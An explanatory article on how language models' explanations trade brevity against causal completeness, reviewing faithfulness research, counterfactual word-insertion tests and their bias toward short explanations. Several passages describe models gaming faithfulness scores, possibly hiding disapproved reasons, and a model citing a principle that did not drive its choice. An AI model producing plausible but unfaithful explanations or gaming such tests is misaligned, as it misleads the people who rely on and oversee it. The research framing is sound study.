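# Brevity and causal completeness in language models' explanations of their decisions

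## What an explanation of a decision should name

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether a claim is true, whom to hire or whether a machine can keep running, and then act on the answers. Often the output also includes a reason for the answer. An explanation is any model-written text that gives a reason for an output, whether it comes before, with or after that output.

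Readers want explanations to be short and to get the causes right. Brevity can be measured in words or in factors, where a factor is a piece of the input, or a condition, that may have influenced the decision. Causal completeness is the extent to which an explanation names the factors that did influence it. Naming more factors takes more words, so completeness can conflict with brevity, though it doesn't have to.

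### A pump with two faults

In an invented example, a language model monitors a cooling pump and advises its operator, the person who runs the system and must act on, check or override the model's output. The model follows one rule. It advises stopping the pump if vibration or bearing temperature exceeds its limit, and a standby pump is available. With V, T and S for the three conditions, the rule is (V or T) and S. One morning all three hold, and the model advises a stop, giving its reason as "vibration is high".

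It is true that high vibration, with a standby ready, is enough for the rule to yield "stop". So the operator tightens the pump's mounting, and the vibration drops, but the advice does not change because the bearing is as hot as before.

| What happens | Vibration | Bearing temperature | Standby pump | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | high | high | available | stop |
| Operator cures the vibration | normal | high | available | stop |
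| Operator cools the bearing | high | normal | available | stop |
| Operator does both | normal | normal | available | keep running |
| Standby breaks down, no repairs | high | high | unavailable | keep running |

A factor is necessary if changing it would change the decision. It is sufficient if, within a stated context, the decision stays the same when one removes the other changeable factors. If we hold the standby pump fixed as the context, vibration and temperature are each sufficient but neither is necessary, because only correcting both changes the advice to "keep running". If the standby may vary too, it is the only factor that is necessary by itself. It is not sufficient, because a plant with a standby and a healthy pump has no reason to stop the pump.

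In the bottom row of the table, both faults are still present, the standby is gone, and the advice changes to "keep running". An operator who has never been told that the standby matters will probably take the change as good news about the pump.

Philosophers have long struggled with overdetermination, where an outcome has two sufficient causes. The usual but-for test counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Vibration and temperature both fail this test, because either was sufficient without the other. The common repair is to apply the test again while imagining the other cause absent. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, illustrate this with a woman who has a tan after visiting both sunny Rome and a tanning salon. If the bearing had been cool, the outcome would have depended on the vibration, so the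 vibration counts as a cause. The temperature counts by the same reasoning.

The advice can be explained completely in fifteen words: "Vibration and bearing temperature are both over limit; either suffices while a standby is available." This names all three factors and shows how they combine. The list "Vibration, bearing temperature, standby pump" also names all three, but the operator can't tell from it whether one repair will be enough.

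### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Anyone can check the pump explanation against the pump rule, but a real language model's explanations are harder to check because the model has no written rule, only a very large number of numerical weights. Faithfulness is agreement between the reasons an explanation states and what actually influenced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing the two. They imagined a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social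 Attribution* (2020) also treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, because persuasion is a goal of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still uses the distinction and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps users reach their goal.

The reason given in "Vibration is high" did influence the output, but the other half of the explanation is missing. A reader who checks only whether the stated reason is real will accept the explanation, so causal completeness needs its own name.

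Jacovi and Goldberg think readers cannot notice such faults by looking carefully, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people perform better with explanations than without does not help either. They describe a fictional system that highlights words in its input as "important". It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and they do better at their task, although every highlight is meaningless. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text, seems to be in the same position as the human reader unless it has separate evidence about the causes.

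Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation approximates a complicated process and so loses information, which means that with enough searching one can find an input on which it goes wrong. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, perhaps for one task or one kind of input at a time. They also point out that many tests assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others, an assumption they do not endorse. The pump is a counterexample. Deleting either the vibration reading or the temperature reading alone changes nothing, so a tester who deletes them one at a time concludes that neither mattered.

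The timing of an explanation also matters. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it and can at best describe what did. Jacovi and Goldberg mention an extreme form, in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to produce similar ones. This training largely ensures that the explanations are plausible, but they are faithful only by chance. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. It can influence the answer because a language model produces each word based on the words before it, but the written steps may not be what led to the answer. Researchers have metrics for this, and Sun devotes a chapter of the thesis to whether those metrics are reliable.

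A hedge is wording, such as "may" or "I am not sure", that lowers the stated certainty of an answer or of a cause. "The pump should probably stop" hedges the answer, while "The pump should stop, possibly because of vibration" hedges a cause. A hedge on the answer can leave every cause in place, and one can check it against the model's record. This is a check of calibration, the agreement between confidence, stated or perceived, and how often the answer is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. A hedge on a cause is harder to check because somebody first has to find out what the cause was. Decisiveness is how firmly an explanation commits to one decision and its causes, and a decisive explanation can easily be wrong or incomplete.

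### Why people leave causes out

People hardly ever give each other complete explanations. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, and one of its main findings is that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event. Instead, they select from its causes. According to Kunz and Kuhlmann's *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024), one or two causes normally suffice, and people give priority to those that are recent, surprising, intentional or immoral.

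The question partly determines which causes an explanation should name. "Why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is an alternative that the questioner often leaves unspoken. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) notes that people ask such questions when an event surprises them because they expected something else. The philosopher Peter Lipton's "Difference Condition" is roughly that an answer must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. The answer can therefore leave out everything the two cases share. *Explainable AI* (2017) concludes from this that one can answer a contrastive question completely without knowing all the causes of the event.

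*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) uses a hiring decision to illustrate how the causes an explanation can omit depend on the alternative being considered. If the question is why a firm hired someone rather than not hiring them, the explanation can omit the fact that they applied. Applying is a cause, but the firm could equally have turned down someone who applied. If the question is why the firm hired this person rather than another candidate, the explanation can also omit the person's college degree if both candidates have one.

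The pump's operator could ask at least two contrastive questions, and each is a good reason to leave something out. Suppose the standby was also available yesterday. If the operator asks, "Why stop today, when yesterday you told me to keep running?", the explanation should name the vibration and the temperature, and can fairly omit the standby. Now suppose a second pump nearby runs just as rough and just as hot but has no standby. If the operator asks, "Why stop this one and not that one?", the standby is the entire answer. Neither question justifies naming the vibration but not the temperature, which is the omission that misled the operator. Both readings must have been normal yesterday, or the advice would have been to stop, so both are part of what changed.

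Jacovi and colleagues also found a way to pose contrastive questions to a neural network directly. Their test network had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first one ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Its last layer scores each label by multiplying an internal vector for the input, h, with a weight vector for that label, w. The difference u = w_P − w_Q is enough to examine why label P won over label Q, because any part of h at right angles to u adds equally to both scores. The researchers then removed a known shortcut, that every content word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, and measured how much the network's preference for "entailment" fell on a scale from −1 to 1. It fell by 0.433 against "neutral" and by 0.006 against "contradiction", so the shortcut largely explains why the network preferred "entailment" to "neutral" but explains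 almost nothing about why it preferred "entailment" to "contradiction". Because the method removes only linear traces of a factor, a figure near zero means that the last layer didn't use the factor, but an earlier layer still might have.

The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and holds that older theories could account for contrast anyway. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports his objection but still recommends contrastive explanations, because explaining one case is simpler than explaining how a whole model works.

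What an explanation should name also depends on what the listener already knows. Kunz and Kuhlmann give the example of Bert, who wears shorts because he is in Malta. The explanation works only for someone who knows that Malta is warm. The choice also depends on what the listener is going to do. Harding and colleagues retell an old example about a fatal road accident, for which the physician cites haemorrhage, the barrister a negligent driver, the carriage-builder a faulty brake and the town planner tall shrubs at the turning. All four can be right, and each picks the part of the same causal story that their own audience can use.

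Language models seem to have learned from human text to explain selectively. Kunz and Kuhlmann had three raters look at each of 200 answers to instructions by GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. At least two raters found an explanation in 137 of the answers. It is unclear how many of those explanations were selective, because a table in the paper gives 79 and the running text gives 61. The raters were asked whether the explanation "lists contributing factors", a loose criterion that counts explanations that name some causes but cannot reveal what they left out. In their discussion, Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that omitting a harmful factor, such as a bias, from an explanation can make a biased model look unbiased.

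### How small an explanation may get

If people select only some causes anyway, a designer might try to define the smallest adequate explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) proposes such a definition for programs that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. It uses a graph that traces how each action affects the state of the world, step by step, until it leads to a reward. A complete explanation of an action lists the whole chain, from the first thing the action changes to the rewards at the end. That would overwhelm people if the graph were large, so a "minimally complete explanation" keeps only the first and last links, with the states at either end of each. The first link gives the immediate reason for the action and the last gives its goal, which earlier psychological work had found to matter most when people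 explain actions.

The explanation method was tested on a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. A typical explanation was that the program builds supply depots rather than barracks to have more supply depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. A study divided 120 people evenly among four conditions. Participants watched clips of the game, read explanations (one group read none), and then predicted the program's next move in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" 1 and a wrong prediction 0, for a maximum of 16.

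| What participants saw | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 |
| Causal explanation with more detail | 10.20 |
| List of relevant variables | 8.97 |
| No explanation | 8.53 |

The plainer causal explanation beat both the list of variables (p = 0.034) and no explanation (p = 0.006). The more detailed one did not reliably beat either (p = 0.316 and p = 0.097). Answering "I don't know" eight times would have scored 8, so the group without explanations had learned close to nothing. However, the study is weak evidence for minimality. The supply-depot chain in the paper's running example is too short to have a middle to remove, so its minimally complete explanation is the complete one. The closest test of minimality compared the plainer causal explanation with the more detailed one and found no reliable difference (p = 0.735). Somebody also has to draw the causal graph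 beforehand, which nobody can do in general for a language model's decision.

A minimally complete explanation can omit the link that matters most to the listener. Suppose that stopping the pump at the plant starts the standby, the standby draws on the emergency power supply, coolant keeps flowing, and the plant stays within its temperature range. The minimally complete explanation would be that stopping the pump starts the standby, so coolant keeps flowing and the temperature holds. If the operator knows that electricians have taken the emergency supply apart this week, this explanation omits the only part the operator needs. The definition selects links by their position in the chain, regardless of their importance or what the listener knows. Madumal and colleagues state that they assume nothing about the listener and that other rules for choosing the middle links are possible. The definition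 also applies only to links that follow one another, so it doesn't show how to shorten an explanation of two faults side by side.

The philosophical argument against minimality begins with side-by-side causes. Under an influential formal definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, an explanation cannot contain a smaller set of factors that would already qualify as one. "Vibration and bearing temperature" therefore cannot be an explanation of the pump advice, because vibration alone qualifies. Harding and colleagues reject this condition. They measure how good an explanation is by how much better the listener does with it than without it. They account separately for the effort of producing and understanding a message, which affects what the speaker chooses to say. They use this account to argue that the best explanation need not be the smallest.

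In their example, Bob comes home to find his milk carton emptier than he left it. He knows that Charlie, Dana or both drank from it, and he asks Alice why his milk is gone. In fact both did, and Bob wants to confront whoever is guilty. If both are guilty, confronting both is worth 1 to him and confronting only one is worth 0. If only one is guilty, confronting the guilty one is worth 1, confronting the innocent one is worth −1, and confronting both is worth 0. Alice can answer "Charlie", "Dana" or "Charlie and Dana".

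Assume that Bob initially finds the three possibilities equally likely. If Alice answers "Charlie", he is left with two of them, Charlie alone or the pair. Confronting Charlie and confronting both now each have an expected value of 0.5, so Bob has no reason to prefer either. If he picks at random, he earns 0.5 on average in the actual situation. If Alice answers "Charlie and Dana", he earns 1. Alice should therefore give the longer answer as long as the penalty for the extra words is less than 0.5.

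Bob does worse if he reasons that Alice would have mentioned Dana had Dana been involved. He concludes that Dana is innocent, confronts Charlie alone and gets 0. In another example from Harding and colleagues, a listener uses this kind of inference to learn something correct from what the speaker leaves out, but in the milk case it misleads Bob. With the standby held fixed, the pump case has the same structure, with two causes that would each be enough on their own. An operator who hears "vibration is high" has some reason to assume that the bearing is fine, but less reason if they know that the explanation had to be short, for example because the display has room for only three words.

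The account still allows short answers. In another example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. For Bob, who is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof, "because of the thatch" is as useful as the full story, so the shorter answer is better if the full one takes any more effort. By the same standard, "vibration is high" is enough for an operator who only has to decide whether to press the stop button, but the fitter who comes to repair the pump needs to know both faults. Word count is also a poor measure of the effort an explanation takes. "A short circuit caused the fire" is usually easier to use than "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire", even though the two may refer to the same event.

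This is a theoretical model, and the authors call its payoffs arbitrary. They do cite psychological studies in which people often preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms to those with fewer. The model makes the simplifying assumptions that the speaker knows the true causes perfectly and wants only to help, and both matter a great deal for language models. Alice knows who drank the milk, but the question of faithfulness leaves open whether a language model has comparable knowledge of its own decisions.

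The length of an explanation need not be fixed in advance. In *Mediators*, Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022) propose a conversational program that gives a short first explanation of another model's output and lets the user ask for more. It is a position paper that describes a design but reports no trial. The design would suit the fitter, who knows to ask what else is wrong, but it would be less help to an operator who reads "vibration is high", assumes the bearing is fine and has no further question.

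## When a faithfulness score favours short explanations

Researchers cannot read the factors behind a decision directly from a language model's weights, so they test explanations by adding a factor themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with one word added. If the answer changes, the added word must be responsible, because nothing else was different. They then check whether the explanation of the new answer mentions that word.

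Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into the Counterfactual Test (CT) in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a model can get a perfect CT score with worthless explanations, and they proposed a score based on correlation instead. The same team then applied the scores to far more models, starting with 62 in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (2025). The expanded version for the 2026 ICLR conference, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, covers 75 models from 13 families. It also shows that the correlation score tends to favour short explanations, because very few of the inserted words affect the answer.

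### Inserting a word

The 75 models include 34 pairs, each consisting of a pretrained model and the same model after instruction tuning. A pretrained model has only learned to continue text, and instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests. The other seven models are proprietary, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. Publicly known sizes range from half a billion to 110 billion parameters, the numerical weights of the network. None of the models is newer than early 2025.

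Every model did the same three tasks. In e-SNLI, it labelled a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In ECQA, it chose one of five answers to a common-sense question, and in ComVE it picked which of two sentences violated common sense. Each question came after ten solved examples, and the model gave its explanation either before or after its answer.

In Siegel and colleagues' test, a program inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, such as "greyish" or "exultantly". Random words often produce nonsense, so a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judges whether each altered sentence still makes sense, and the researchers keep only the most natural 5 per cent. (In 2024 they kept 20 per cent, but many of those sentences turned out to be very odd.) They then test 20,000 insertions per task. The tested models always output their most probable next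 word, which rules out random sampling as the cause of a changed answer. An explanation counts as mentioning the inserted word if it contains that word or another with the same stem.

Qwen 2.5 72B also took the test. Its answers to four ECQA questions cover the possible outcomes:

| Question, with the inserted word in italics | Answer before | Answer after | Does the explanation mention the word? |
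|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes just *puckishly* expressing yourself is the best way to be what? | understood | fun | yes ("puckish behavior") |
| Where do you *relentlessly* play board games? | house | den | no |
| If I wanted to *nutritionally* analyze some material, where should I go? | science lab | science lab | yes ("nutritional content") |
| In what *sadistic* society did slaves outnumber the citizens? | ancient Rome | ancient Rome | no |

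A faithful model would produce only outcomes like those in the top and bottom rows. The board-games row shows that a long explanation can be causally incomplete. The prompt asked for a "very comprehensive" explanation, and the model wrote more than a hundred words discussing each of the five options. But it never mentioned the word "relentlessly", which had raised the probability of "den" from 9.3 to 97 per cent.

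### Repeating the whole input

In the form that Siegel and colleagues use, the CT score is the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanation mentions. Atanasova and colleagues reported the opposite figure, the share that the explanation leaves out, and called it unfaithfulness. They put it negatively because failing the test is a sign that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing doesn't show that it is faithful. Using a second program that learned which words to insert, they found unfaithful explanations for up to 46 per cent of the inputs in one dataset. Adding the random insertions brought the highest total to 59 per cent.

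The flaw that Siegel and colleagues noticed in 2024 is easy to exploit. A model that always copies its input word for word as its explanation gets a perfect score, because the copy always contains the inserted word. But a reader can't learn from the copy which words mattered. An informative explanation also has to leave out what made no difference.

Their replacement, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), uses all the insertions, including those that left the answer unchanged. For each insertion, it records whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 or 0) and how far the word shifted the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes. For example, one ECQA question is how someone in a new relationship is likely to feel about kissing. Inserting "thoughtfully" before "kissing" lowered Qwen's probability for "shyness"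 from 71.7 to 0.6 per cent and raised "happiness" from 28.1 to 92.7, "like" from 0.2 to 5.8 and "pleasure" from 0 to 0.8. The changes add up to 142.1 percentage points, and half of that is a shift of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The CCT is the correlation between shift and mention over all insertions. It is positive if explanations tend to mention words that caused larger shifts more often than words that caused smaller ones.

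Measuring the shift also removes an arbitrary threshold. In CT, a word that raises an answer's probability from 49 to 51 per cent can change the top choice and so count fully, while a word that raises it from 1 to 49 per cent may not count at all.

Siegel and colleagues compared the two tests in 2024 on Llama 2, a family of pretrained models from Meta, which answered first and then explained:

| Task | CT unfaithfulness, 7 billion parameters | CT unfaithfulness, 70 billion | CCT, 7 billion | CCT, 70 billion |
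|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 32.5% | 29.3% | 0.245 | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 30.4% | 24.1% | 0.047 | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 81.3% | 70.0% | 0.040 | 0.172 |

The explanations on ECQA are the most faithful of the three sets according to the CT but close to worthless according to the CCT, and the CCT seems to be right. The models wrote long explanations on ECQA that repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words had any effect. The models picked up this habit from the 20 solved examples in their prompt. ECQA's human-written explanations are long because the writers had to justify the right option and refute the other four.

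Computing the CCT requires the model's probabilities, which companies don't always release for proprietary models. For the larger study, the team therefore used a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which records only whether the answer changed instead of the size of the shift. The score is then a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, known as the phi coefficient. This simplification seems to lose little information. In the 62-model version, the phi-CCT accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in the CCT across all combinations of model, task and prompt, while the original CT accounted for 6 per cent.

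Siegel and colleagues also prove that copying the input cannot beat either correlation score. Imagine a model whose mentions are statistically independent of whether the words mattered, so that its explanations carry no information about causes. With unlimited data, such a model can still score a perfect 1 on CT. On the CCT or the phi-CCT it scores 0, because two independent quantities do not correlate. (A model that literally mentions every inserted word has no correlation score at all, since the formula then divides zero by zero.)

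The proof covers only explanations that carry no information. A model under training could still find easier ways to score well than explaining its decision honestly. Siegel and colleagues give the example of explanations that mention only adjectives and adverbs, the only kinds of word the test inserts. They also worry that a model could learn to be faithful except where people would disapprove of its real reasons. The concern is practical because *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) builds its altered sentences in much the same way, by inserting adjectives and adverbs and having a language model rank the results for naturalness.

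CT is still used despite its weakness. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) counts how often explanations omit the inserted word to measure whether rewriting makes them more faithful. If the rewriting also makes explanations longer, part of any improvement could come from the extra length.

### When few insertions matter

Correlation solves the copying problem but introduces a length bias. We can treat an explanation as a detector for words that matter. An insertion is impactful if it changes the model's answer and harmless if it doesn't. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of impactful insertions that the explanations mention. It equals the CT score and is the test's closest measure of causal completeness. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless insertions that the explanations mention. Longer explanations usually raise both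 rates.

Let P be the number of impactful insertions and N the number of harmless ones. The phi score is then

φ = √(P × N) × (TPR − FPR) / √(mentions × non-mentions)

where "mentions" is the number of insertions that the explanations mention, of either kind, and "non-mentions" is the number they leave out. Siegel and colleagues write the same formula with the ratio k = P/N:

φ = √k × (TPR − FPR) / √[(k × TPR + FPR) × (k × (1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)]

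The ratio k affects the score, but it depends on how often a random word happens to change the answer, which is unrelated to how the explanation is written.

In an invented example, a model can explain itself in two styles. Terse explanations include 40 per cent of the impactful words and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, while full explanations include 90 per cent and 40 per cent respectively. We test both styles on 10,000 insertions, of which 140 change the answer. This matches the actual rate of 1.4 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE.

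| | Terse style | Full style |
|---|---|---|
| Impactful words mentioned, out of 140 | 56 | 126 |
| Harmless words mentioned, out of 9,860 | 493 | 3,944 |
| Phi score | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Phi score if 5,000 insertions were impactful and 5,000 harmless | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The terse style scores higher although it leaves out 84 of the 140 words that changed the answer. The gap between the two rates is wider for the full style, at 0.50 against 0.35, but the full style also mentions almost 4,000 harmless words, which more than double the score's denominator. Moving from terse to full adds mentions of 70 impactful words and 3,451 harmless ones, or about 49 harmless words for each impactful one. With equal numbers of impactful and harmless insertions, the same move would add 2,500 impactful words and only 1,750 harmless ones, and the full style would score higher. The two styles score the same when about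 26 per cent of insertions change the answer.

The ranking of the two styles therefore reverses, although neither style has changed. When impactful words are this rare, mentioning even a small share of the harmless ones lowers the score sharply. A style that mentioned every impactful word and 5 per cent of the harmless ones would score only 0.46.

The same rarity causes a different problem for scores that count only failures. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts both tests to models that take images as input. Its version of CT is 1 minus the share of all examples in which the answer changed and the explanation left out the cause. In the invented example, the terse style would score 0.992 and the full style 0.999, but a model that never mentioned any inserted word would still score 0.986. The paper therefore also reports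 how often the explanation mentions the cause when the answer changed.

Siegel and colleagues observed the scores' preference for brevity when they tested Qwen 2.5 72B. They either added a sentence to the prompt asking for a "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive" explanation, or gave no instruction about length. By both the CCT and the phi-CCT, the model seemed more faithful when asked for concise explanations than for comprehensive ones. The effect was most pronounced on ComVE, where only about 280 of 20,000 insertions (1.4 per cent) changed the model's answer. This preference comes entirely from how the score is calculated, though human and machine graders may also favour certain lengths.

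An operator who has to read every explanation might well accept some omissions to avoid reading 49 irrelevant words for each useful one. But then somebody should decide how bad an omission is compared with a distraction. That weighting is only implicit in the phi score, and it differs between datasets. The insertions were also random, so the 1.4 per cent figure doesn't indicate how often the factors in a real decision matter, and in the pump example all three did.

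### Scoring all the lengths together

The team's remedy, F-AUROC, doesn't depend on how rare the impactful insertions are. It treats each of the five length instructions as one setting of the detector and plots its FPR on the horizontal axis and its TPR on the vertical. Two more points can be added without running a model, (0, 0) for an empty explanation and (1, 1) for a copy of the whole input. F-AUROC is the area under the curve formed by joining the outermost points with straight lines. The area is 0.5 if mentions carry no information and 1 if some setting mentions every impactful word and no harmless one.

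The invented model has only two settings, (0.05, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.90), so the area consists of three strips:

- from 0 to 0.05, a width of 0.05 times an average height of 0.20, which is 0.01
- from 0.05 to 0.40, a width of 0.35 times an average height of 0.65, which is 0.2275
- from 0.40 to 1, a width of 0.60 times an average height of 0.95, which is 0.57

They add up to 0.8075, or about 0.81, regardless of whether 1.4 per cent or half of the insertions are impactful.

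The straight lines are legitimate because a user could reach any point on them by mixing settings. For example, tossing a coin before each question to choose between the terse and full prompts would, on average, give rates halfway between the two. The area is also larger for a model that can write at different lengths. A model that can use both styles gets 0.81, while one that ignores the instructions gets 0.75 if it always uses the full style and 0.675 if it always uses the terse one.

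F-AUROC does not assess individual explanations. A reader sees one explanation at one length, and the area under the whole curve does not show whether that length was right for them. Two models with the same area could also differ greatly at the short end, where many products would use them. A developer choosing a prompt still needs the two rates for each setting. The rate for impactful words is less certain because it is based on far fewer cases, especially on ComVE.

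### Larger models and instruction tuning

Within each family, larger models got higher F-AUROC scores than smaller ones. The curves for Qwen 2.5, which comes in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, show that a larger model can mention more of the impactful words without mentioning more of the harmless ones, so the improvement is more than a change of style. All the faithfulness scores also rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC tracked it most closely. Scores rose less consistently with size in the earlier Llama 2 results. On e-SNLI, the 13-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 7-billion one by both CT and the CCT, though the 70-billion model was clearly the best.

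Instruction-tuned models got higher phi scores than pretrained models on ECQA, but lower scores on e-SNLI. The e-SNLI result is not what one might hope for, since instruction-tuned models are trained to answer people's requests, while pretrained models merely imitate the human explanations in their prompts.

Length probably accounts for much of this. Pretrained models write explanations about as long as the human examples they imitate, which are shorter than instruction-tuned models' explanations on e-SNLI and ComVE and longer on ECQA. Pretrained models also mention fewer inserted words of either kind than instruction-tuned models do on e-SNLI and ComVE, and more of both kinds on ECQA. The group with the shorter explanations got the better phi score on both e-SNLI and ECQA, as we would expect from the arithmetic.

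For models of the same size, the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions often fell at different points on the same trade-off curve between mentioning impactful words and leaving out harmless ones. Instruction tuning lets users control how long an explanation is, but Siegel and colleagues found little evidence that it improves the trade-off itself. Asking the model to explain before answering didn't generally help either. It usually failed to improve accuracy on these tasks, so the answers may not have depended much on the reasoning that preceded them.

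A later study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), casts some doubt on how far the benefit of size extends. It used a different method to test 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Faithfulness rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family and tended to rise in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. The researchers suggest that weak models explain themselves badly and that size stops mattering much beyond a modest level of ability. Noah Siegel co-wrote both studies, so the difference seems unlikely to reflect a dispute between research groups. The earlier finding may not carry over to newer models or to another way of measuring.

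### What an inserted word can miss

The test checks only whether an explanation contains the inserted word, which is a crude proxy for whether it explains the word's role. An explanation counts as mentioning the word even if it calls the word irrelevant to the answer, and illogical reasoning doesn't lower the score if the right words are present. The test also misses synonyms. When "crushingly" was inserted before "competing" in a question about people competing for resources, Qwen's explanation referred to "intense competition", which a human reader might accept as a mention. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to make these judgements, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors.

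Inserting one word at a time, like deleting the pump's readings one at a time, misses a cause when another is enough to produce the same decision. If the vibration already justifies a stop, adding that the bearing is hot doesn't change the advice, so the test treats the bearing temperature as having no effect. It then counts any mention of the bearing as a false positive and gives "Vibration is high" a better score, which penalises the causal completeness the operator needed.

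Some insertions also undermine the task, because ComVE assumes that exactly one of its two sentences violates common sense. One pair is "Japan is the main currency used in Yen" and "Yen is the main currency used in Japan". When "silently" was added before "used" in the second sentence, Qwen chose that sentence as the false one, explaining that nobody uses a currency silently. Both sentences were now strange, and the model had to pick one. It is still fair to check whether the explanation mentions "silently", and it does, but the choice is very unlike any decision a person would want explained.

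Mayne and colleagues think random insertions are unsuitable because they make inputs less realistic and change only one thing at a time. They instead use real records, such as those of heart patients or employees, and compare cases that differ in at most two features. A second language model, the predictor, receives the first model's answer to one case and predicts its answer to a similar case, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. If the explanation raised accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the score would be 9/30, or 0.30. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Copying the input into the explanation should not raise the score, because the predictor already has the input, and extra words lower the score only if they confuse the predictor.

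By this measure, the explanations carried information about how the models decide. They also did better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle run over four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

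That case is relevant to the most serious gap in the word-insertion results. Common-sense questions involve no reasoning that an explanation would need to conceal. If there is one natural way to reach the answer, a competent model will probably use it, and a model that has learned to write explanations people find convincing will describe it. The explanation would then be faithful by coincidence, without the model having any access to its own reasons. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest tasks that would distinguish coincidence from real access, such as questions with several plausible routes to an answer, or tasks on which a model can reach full accuracy only by using information it has been told to ignore. They did not test their 75 models on either kind of task.

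## When graders reward brevity or length

The phi score favours short explanations only as a side effect of how it is calculated. Often people or an LLM judge grade explanations directly, and these graders can prefer short or long ones for reasons that have little to do with what caused the decision.

### Six points for explaining a bug

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, used a grading scheme that awards a point for brevity. The language models GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast explained why a program had failed a test. These explanations are easier to check than a model's explanation of its own decision, because a developer can change the code and rerun the test.

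The researchers took 12 bugs, each within a single function, from a public collection of faults in Java programs. They translated the code into Python so that the models would be less likely to remember the published fixes. This seems to have worked, since without an explanation the models repaired 72 to 78 per cent of the Java originals but only 31 to 50 per cent of the translations.

Each explanation can earn six points, and its score is the unweighted sum:

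| Criterion | What earns the point | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | a US school grade level of 12 or lower | a standard readability formula |
| Problem identification | naming the correct problem | LLM judge |
| Causal chain | a coherent chain from the fault to the failure | LLM judge |
| Actionability | concrete next steps for a developer | LLM judge |
| Grounding | at least two references to lines or functions in the code | a count |
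| Brevity | being short enough | LLM judge |

In each run, the same model wrote the explanation, judged it and tried to repair the bug.

The researchers also varied which of eight pieces of evidence the models received: the code, the failing test, the error message, the function's documentation and four "slices", which are selections of code lines that probably affected the failure. The models got each piece alone (8 contexts), every pair (28), every set of three (56) and all eight together, for 93 contexts in total. DeepSeek's explanations from two pieces of evidence scored about 1.18 points higher if one was the code and 0.97 higher if one was the test. Documentation lowered its scores.

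To check the judges against people, Porbeck and colleagues asked 12 participants with a software background to grade 24 explanations on the four criteria that the LLM judge grades. The judges' figures below are averages over the three models.

| Criterion | People awarded the point | LLM judges awarded the point | Judge agreed with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem identification | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% |
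| Causal chain | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
| Actionability | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% |
| Brevity | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% |

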